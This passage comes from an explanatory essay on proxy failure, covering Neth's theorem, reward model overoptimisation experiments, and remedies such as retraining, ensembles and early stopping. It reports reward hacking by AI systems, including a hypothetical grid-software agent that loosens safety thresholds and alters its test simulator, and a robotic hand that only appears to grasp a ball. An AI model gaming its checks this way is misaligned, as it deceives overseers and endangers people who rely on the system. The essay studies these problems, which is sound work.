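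They prove that if Compactness holds, maximising any proxy that omits features will push true utility below any given level, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. The example of happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −100 instead of 0, the agent would give up another 100 units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would be about −95.7.

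One of Neth's two objections is that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure, because features may not be able to fall far enough to leave the agent worse off. For example, if beauty can't go below 0, Compactness still holds, but the agent who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. The theorem shows how bad things would get if features had no lower limit, but it establishes little about cases where they have one.

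He also thinks that Compactness is too strong, since it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Suppose true utility is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y))

This formula ranks states exactly as x + y does, but its values lie between 0 and 1. Every state therefore has a utility of at least 0, so the set of states that reach this level within the cost limit is unbounded, and Compactness fails. Yet the best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and an agent who maximises happiness still ends up with no beauty. Whether maximising the proxy makes things worse shouldn't depend on which of these formulas we use. This objection is convincing, especially since unbounded utility functions cause serious problems in decisions under uncertainty.

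### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its lowest value. Maximising the proxy drives all unmentioned features to their lowest values, so it can't lead to a best state if Minimal Balance holds. In the example, the best state has 3.32 units of beauty, so the condition is met.

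Leaving a value out of the measure is sometimes harmless, though. Suppose a unit of beauty is worth twice as much as a unit of happiness, and happiness takes more resources to produce. True utility is x + 2y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the resource limit is 2^(x + 3) + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state then has no happiness and about 3.58 units of beauty. An agent who maximised beauty alone would reach the same state, so leaving out happiness would lose no value.

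Minimal Balance implies only that the agent misses the best outcome, and almost everyone misses it anyway. *Actual Balance* holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its lowest value at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy must then leave the agent worse off than doing nothing.

The highest true utility possible without beauty in the example is 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for the agent who starts at (3, 3), whose true utility is 6, but not for the agent who starts at (2, 2), whose true utility is 4.

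These conditions also require less precision about value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so someone who doubts that value comes in exact amounts can accept both.

Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A department whose papers have some significance would probably be worse off if its papers had no significance, however many it published. He compares this to Chesterton's fence, the principle that people shouldn't remove a fence until they know why someone put it there.

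However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming what Neth wants to show. The theorem already establishes that the agent will end up with every unmentioned feature at its lowest level, and Actual Balance adds that all such states are worse than the present one. So the argument is only as strong as the case for Actual Balance in a given situation. The condition still gives people something definite to check. The official can pick something the waiting-time target leaves out, such as the accuracy of diagnoses, and ask whether any reduction in waiting could make up for diagnoses being as inaccurate as possible.

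Actual Balance is also harder to satisfy when things are going badly. If patients are dying in the queue, a crude campaign to cut waiting times might make things better overall, even if everything else about the service gets worse. Consequentialists often choose to work on the worst problems, so maximising a simple measure is more likely to do some good in the cases they choose.

### How much the proxy loses

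Neth defines two measures of the harm. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility the agent gets by maximising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the true utility of the starting state minus the true utility the agent gets by maximising the proxy.

| Starting state | True utility at the start | After maximising happiness | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
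| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |

Ideal proxy loss is the most value it would be worth giving up to maximise true utility instead of the proxy. Suppose that learning to measure beauty and weigh it against happiness would use up 1 unit of value. The agent could then reach 6.64 − 1 = 5.64, which is better than the 4.25 from maximising happiness alone. If it would use up 3 units, the agent could reach only 3.64 and would do better to maximise happiness.

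But an agent can also leave things alone. An agent who starts at (3, 3) already has 6 units, so giving up 1 unit to end up with 5.64 would be a mistake. This agent should make the trade only if it requires giving up less than 0.64 units.

### Neth's dilemma

According to decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but they have to decide which one. Neth calls a function *broad* if it is sensitive to many features of the world and *narrow* if it is sensitive to only a few. A broad function may capture what people care about, but nobody can write it down and calculate with it. People can do this with a narrow one, such as income or years of life, but maximising it will often lead to proxy failure. Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures are "often self-defeating in the long run". He applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, the movement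 that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

Someone might reply that agents don't need to write down a function because, by the representation theorems, anyone with suitably consistent preferences already maximises one. Neth answers that this gives agents very little guidance, since a person who wanted everyone else to suffer could have perfectly consistent preferences.

A better reply is that people can compare acts without any formula, as Jill could with her three drugs. She could also have taken John's fear of hospitals into account without giving it a number. The dilemma is therefore more serious for people who decide by maximising an explicit quantity than for those who use judgment to choose between a few options.

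People who estimate consequences directly also leave things out, so judgment doesn't completely remove the problem. If the official never thinks about loneliness, their estimates of well-being will omit it too. If they then search thousands of possible policies for the one with the highest estimate, they may find one that saves money by isolating patients. Direct aiming can therefore fail in the same way as aiming at a proxy, and Neth's argument gives consequentialists no general reason to prefer it to proxies.

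The theorem concerns goals and measures, which can always be pursued further, at least until resources run out. A rule such as "treat the longest-waiting patient first" leaves nothing more to maximise once the official has followed it. The same is true of Juan's devotion to Linda, which doesn't require him to make her as happy as possible at any cost. Rules and commitments can do harm in other ways, but the theorem applies to them only if someone turns them into quantities, for example by rewarding staff for the number of times they follow a rule.

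### The long run

The theorem describes where maximisation ends, but not how quickly the agent gets there. The agent who starts at (3, 3) can move all the way to (4, 2) while staying better off than at the start. An official with a small budget and a two-year contract may never pursue a target far enough to do harm. Neth quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, "in the long run we are all dead", but thinks it would be foolish to count on dying before a proxy fails.

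The harm can also begin at once. An agent who starts at the best state, about (3.32, 3.32), loses value with the first step towards more happiness. Without knowing the starting point and the path, nobody can say how far it is safe to pursue a proxy.

More powerful maximisers are likely to reach the harmful stage sooner. Neth gives this as one reason to be especially concerned about AI systems, which developers often train by heavily optimising a proxy. He cites experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which true quality also rose and then fell as AI systems were trained on a simplified measure of it.

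### Uncertainty and errors in the proxy

The agents in the model know exactly what their acts will cause. Neth suggests adding uncertainty by treating each number as the *expected* amount of a feature. The theorem still holds, but this version leaves out how the features vary together. Suppose happiness and beauty are worthless without each other, so that true utility is x × y. One policy is certain to produce 2 units of each. Another has an equal chance of producing 4 units of happiness and no beauty, or 4 units of beauty and no happiness. Both policies produce the same expected amounts, but the first is worth 4 and the second is always worth 0.

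*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines a different kind of uncertainty, in which the proxy differs from the true goal by a random error. It finds that choosing options with very high proxy scores remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selecting more strongly for high proxy scores first becomes useless and then harmful.

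Suppose clinics have true scores between 0 and 10, but one record in a thousand contains a typing mistake that adds between 1,000 and 100,000 points. An official who picks the top clinic out of ten has about a 99% chance of seeing no such mistake and therefore finding the best clinic. If the official picks from 10,000 clinics instead, about ten records will contain mistakes. The clinic with the highest score will almost certainly be one of these, and is likely to be ordinary.

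This goes beyond the optimizer's curse, under which the best-looking option is overrated but may still be the best choice. When huge errors are possible, a very high score may mainly indicate a huge error.

### Proxies that omit nothing

Neth's results mostly concern proxies that leave out features. He points out that a proxy can also include every feature but combine them too simply, for example by adding them up when some matter more than others. A person may also care about one thing but measure another that usually goes with it. The theorem partly covers this last case. If the two compete for resources, maximising the measured one will drive the other to its lowest value, however closely the two were correlated before.

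In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every feature people care about but set the wrong trade-offs between them. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant using a proxy that increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the proxy gives enough weight to quantity, the system could still spend the whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible.

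In some states, nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. If even one of these states is very bad, maximising some proxy of this kind leads to it. In the example of happiness and beauty, one such state has 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. An agent would reach it by maximising 20x + y, even though this proxy includes beauty.

Only badly wrong weights would do so much damage here. An agent who gives happiness double its proper weight, and so maximises 2x + y, ends up with about 3.74 units of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. True utility is then 6.47, only 0.17 below the maximum. Including a feature with roughly the right weight can therefore be much better than leaving it out.

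Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can be accurate about nearly every outcome and still lead to disaster. In their example, two trains approach two switches at a railway junction. The best outcome is for both trains to go straight on, the next best are for only one of them to turn, and the worst is for both to turn, because they will crash. A proxy could value the other three outcomes correctly but give the crash the highest value, so anyone who maximised it would cause the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 possible settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them could still lead to disaster.

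These results show that such proxies exist, but not that people are likely to adopt them. A railway manager would reject a measure if they saw that it gave its highest score to a crash. But a junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, too many to check by hand.

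## How hard to pursue a proxy, and when to replace it

A proxy that helps a weak optimiser can ruin a strong one. Suppose the safety measure for the junction with 20 switches is wrong about only one of the million or so settings, a crash that gets the highest score. A manager who scores 100 random settings and picks the best has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the crash, and will probably end up with a good setting. A computer that scores every setting is certain to choose the crash.

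### When competence makes a proxy dangerous

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analyse this problem for AI systems. In one of their examples, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would do little harm, because nobody would accept its changes to the code. But a highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. It could then loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator that tests its code, which would reduce outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

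In Marklund and colleagues' model, a true reward function gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this function down, so the agent receives a proxy. The agent knows how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy scores only outcomes, not actions, which is all the researchers mean by a "consequentialist" objective.

They compare this agent with two baselines. The first is the best expected result of a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. For the grid, this roughly means carrying on as before. The second is the best expected result of a capable agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to those preferences. They consider cases where the second baseline is close to zero and far below the first, because such an agent would rearrange the world to no good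 purpose. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any expected result below it catastrophic.

Their first theorem concerns how much information the proxy must carry about the true reward function if the agent is to reach the threshold. In bits, this is at least

(1 ÷ p) × [t × log₂(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))]

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. Attainability, p, is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. If this chance differs between outcomes, p is the highest value.

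Suppose t is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The part in square brackets is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives about 2.33 million bits.

The total is so large because the agent may be unable to reach the outcome that the proxy ranks first, or any of the next thousand. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent has to go through about a million of them to find one it can reach. About the first million outcomes in the proxy's ranking therefore need to be mostly good, which takes about 2.33 bits per outcome.

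A person's answer about which of two outcomes is better carries at most one bit. At ten seconds per answer, 2.33 million answers would take about 6,500 hours, which a large company could afford. If attainability were one in a trillion, collecting enough answers would take about 740,000 years. The baseline term b matters much less, since lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million only raises the total to about 9 million bits.

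Marklund and colleagues think the requirement would be too demanding for a real coding agent. They suggest that fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound includes only the information needed to pick out good outcomes, which can be far less than a full description, as in the example above, where it is 2.33 bits per outcome.

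### How much the bound assumes

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. It also assumes that which outcomes an agent can bring about is independent of how good they are, although people build hospitals and power grids to make good outcomes easier to reach. Finally, it assumes that once we know the true reward function, the proxy carries no further information about the environment.

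A second version of the theorem relaxes the first assumption. It divides outcomes into groups and assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally good, so an agent that learns the value of one knows the value of the rest. The values of different groups are still independent. The formula is the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent could reach at least one outcome in a given group.

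Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. There is then about a 63% chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group, so the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. If so, a group is no easier to reach than any of its members, and the bound stays at 2.33 million bits.

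Their reply is plausible for outcomes that differ only in small details, but less convincing for a broad group of outcomes such as "most of the patients recover", because a capable agent that can't bring about one kind of recovery can often bring about another. The theorem therefore explains how competence could make pursuing an imperfect proxy disastrous, but doesn't establish that this would happen with the proxies people actually use.

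### Why a little pressure can help

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that pursues the proxy only to a limited extent. It starts with an equal mixture of the best uninformed policies, then shifts towards those with a higher expected proxy reward. The new probability of each policy is proportional to

old probability × e^(λ × expected proxy reward)

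where λ measures optimisation pressure. For example, suppose there are two policies, and the proxy scores one of them 1 unit higher than the other. When λ is 0, the agent chooses each policy half the time. When λ is 1, it chooses the higher-scoring policy 73% of the time, and when λ is 5, more than 99%.

The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies might turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy exists for which optimising with some positive level of pressure does better on average than the uninformed policies. The proof uses a proxy that combines a small component of the true reward with random noise. The noise is as likely to favour a worse policy as a better one, so a slight shift towards higher-scoring policies is an improvement on average.

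This doesn't show how hard one can safely pursue a proxy. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and if a proxy ranks policies in the wrong order, even the first step in pursuing it does harm. Still, it suggests a sensible way to use proxies. A health official with several well-tried ways of running a clinic, and no other reason to prefer one, could choose the one with the shortest waiting times. Designing a new kind of clinic to minimize waits would be much riskier.

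### Experiments with learned proxies

Companies often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against such a proxy. Because human judgments are expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices to serve as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

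With the second method, the gain in true score followed the formula

d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from where they started, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, the gain would peak at 2.5 when d was 5 and disappear when d was 10. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data led to higher true scores.

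Gao and colleagues think the true score falls after its peak mainly because of answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when answers become far too long. Ordinary random error can't explain the fall, because if a proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Shrinking every score by the same proportion, a remedy for the optimizer's curse, wouldn't help here, because the same answer would still have the highest score.

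The pattern also appears with newer kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy is a score for how well an answer meets a written list of criteria. On medical questions that differed from the training questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar test on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

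Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far to pursue a proxy given the amount of data it was trained on. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter model made the comparisons, and its scores were again treated as the true scores. The highest true score reachable by pursuing a proxy rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

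Their theory predicts this. In a simplified model, the average gain in true score can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true scores, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. K is the divergence budget, a limit on how far the model may move from its starting behaviour. Once K is larger than the logarithm, raising it further can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. If q is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million justifies a budget less than twice as large. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 37%.

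These experiments leave out part of the problem, because the researchers decided what would count as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that people's choices may also differ from what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

### Changing the proxy

Neth considers several remedies for proxy failure. One is to obey the axioms of decision theory. An agent can do this without knowing what is truly valuable, but it gives no protection against proxy failure, because preferences can be consistent and still harmful.

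A more promising remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model showed how maximisation drives down whatever a proxy omits, also gave a procedure for avoiding this. The agent compares how much value a little more of each feature would add per unit of resources. It then trades off only the features with the highest and lowest ratios, keeps the others constant, and repeats the comparison. In the example of happiness and beauty, x units of happiness and y units of beauty require 2^x + 2^y units of resources. An agent with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty would need four times as many resources for a little more happiness as for a little more beauty. Since both are equally valuable, it should shift resources to beauty.

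Under the Compactness condition, this procedure leads to the best feasible state. But the agent has to measure every feature and know how much each adds to true value. As Neth says, it is then unclear why the agent would need a proxy.

A less demanding method is to collect new judgments periodically and build a new proxy from them. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new proxy for each, would raise the final true score by β × d × log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. On this formula, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

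Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the proxies came closer to the true preferences. However, with some ways of starting each round, the language model often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. It proposes continually adjusting the reward model as the language model changes, so that the language model can't exploit a fixed pattern.

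Marklund and colleagues' argument is also weaker when the designer can replace the proxy, because it applies to a proxy that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. A designer who can wait to see which outcomes are attainable doesn't need to rank the unattainable ones. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer would then have to judge those outcomes correctly, but wouldn't need a complete theory of value.

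### Using several proxies

An official might instead combine waiting times with survival rates and patients' ratings. This makes it harder to raise the overall score by exploiting a fault in one measure, but it helps only as far as the measures have different faults. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the formula for the error in an average of J proxies. If each proxy's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between errors is ρ, the variance of the combined error is

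σ² × [1 ÷ J + ρ × (J − 1) ÷ J]

Averaging five proxies with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and it would stay above 50% even with a thousand proxies.

Agreement between proxies doesn't show that they are right. Suppose five measures all rate a clinic 10 points too high because its patients are afraid to complain. The scores would be the same if the clinic were 10 points better and the measures were accurate. Afrin and Shihab prove that distinguishing such cases requires an outside check or further assumptions in addition to the proxies' scores.

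AI judges also had to pick the best of 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, where the correct answers provide an outside check. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average, and they overrated their choices less. No method of weighting the judges clearly picked better answers than a simple average. In another test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

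An official who uses several proxies needs some evidence about true value to find out which errors the proxies share. Neth adds that the proxies may all omit something that nobody can measure.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's last remedy is "chill optimization". The agent pursues the best proxy it can find, stops if true value starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. It needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. For example, an agent that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty would stop just before it began to give up beauty. Its true utility would then be 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64.

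If every step towards the proxy does harm from the start, an agent gains nothing from this method, but it soon stops. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour had much the same effect as early stopping. The true score levelled off sooner, but was no higher for the same distance moved than it was without the penalty.

*EvalStop* (2026) proposes automatically ending a training run when a separate score for quality falls a set number of times in a row, and keeping the best earlier version. Random errors can make the score fall even when quality is steady. If those errors are independent, any four successive scores then have a 1 in 24 chance of showing three falls in a row. Waiting for more falls would reduce false alarms but allow more damage. An official has no saved version to go back to. Appointments can be made longer again, but the patients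 whose illnesses went unnoticed may already have died.

Neth points out that harm can take time to appear. Suppose shorter appointments cause doctors to miss cancers that become obvious three years later. By the time the official sees a decline, patients will have had shorter appointments for three years. It can also be hard to tell what caused a decline. A flu epidemic might raise deaths even while shorter waits are saving lives, and dropping the target would then be a mistake. Comparing clinics that have the target with similar clinics that don't would help, but often there is no suitable comparison.

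### Noticing that proxy and value have parted

Replacing a proxy, combining several, or stopping early can prevent proxy failure only if someone can notice that the proxy and value have diverged. Researchers can notice this in an experiment because they have the true scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that outside experiments, nobody can observe the true reward directly, and a judge's score mixes quality with biases such as a preference for long answers. Railton's counterfactual condition depends on the same ability, since Juan has to notice when his way of living stops serving the good.

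An official therefore needs evidence about patients' lives that doesn't come from the target. An outside doctor could study 50 randomly chosen patients in depth each year and ask about things the target leaves out. The official should keep these reviews out of staff bonuses, which would give staff a reason to improve the reviews instead of the care. If the reviews are thorough and reveal harm quickly, the official can push harder on waiting times. But nobody can review effects centuries away, so anyone using a proxy for them has to decide in advance how far to pursue it.
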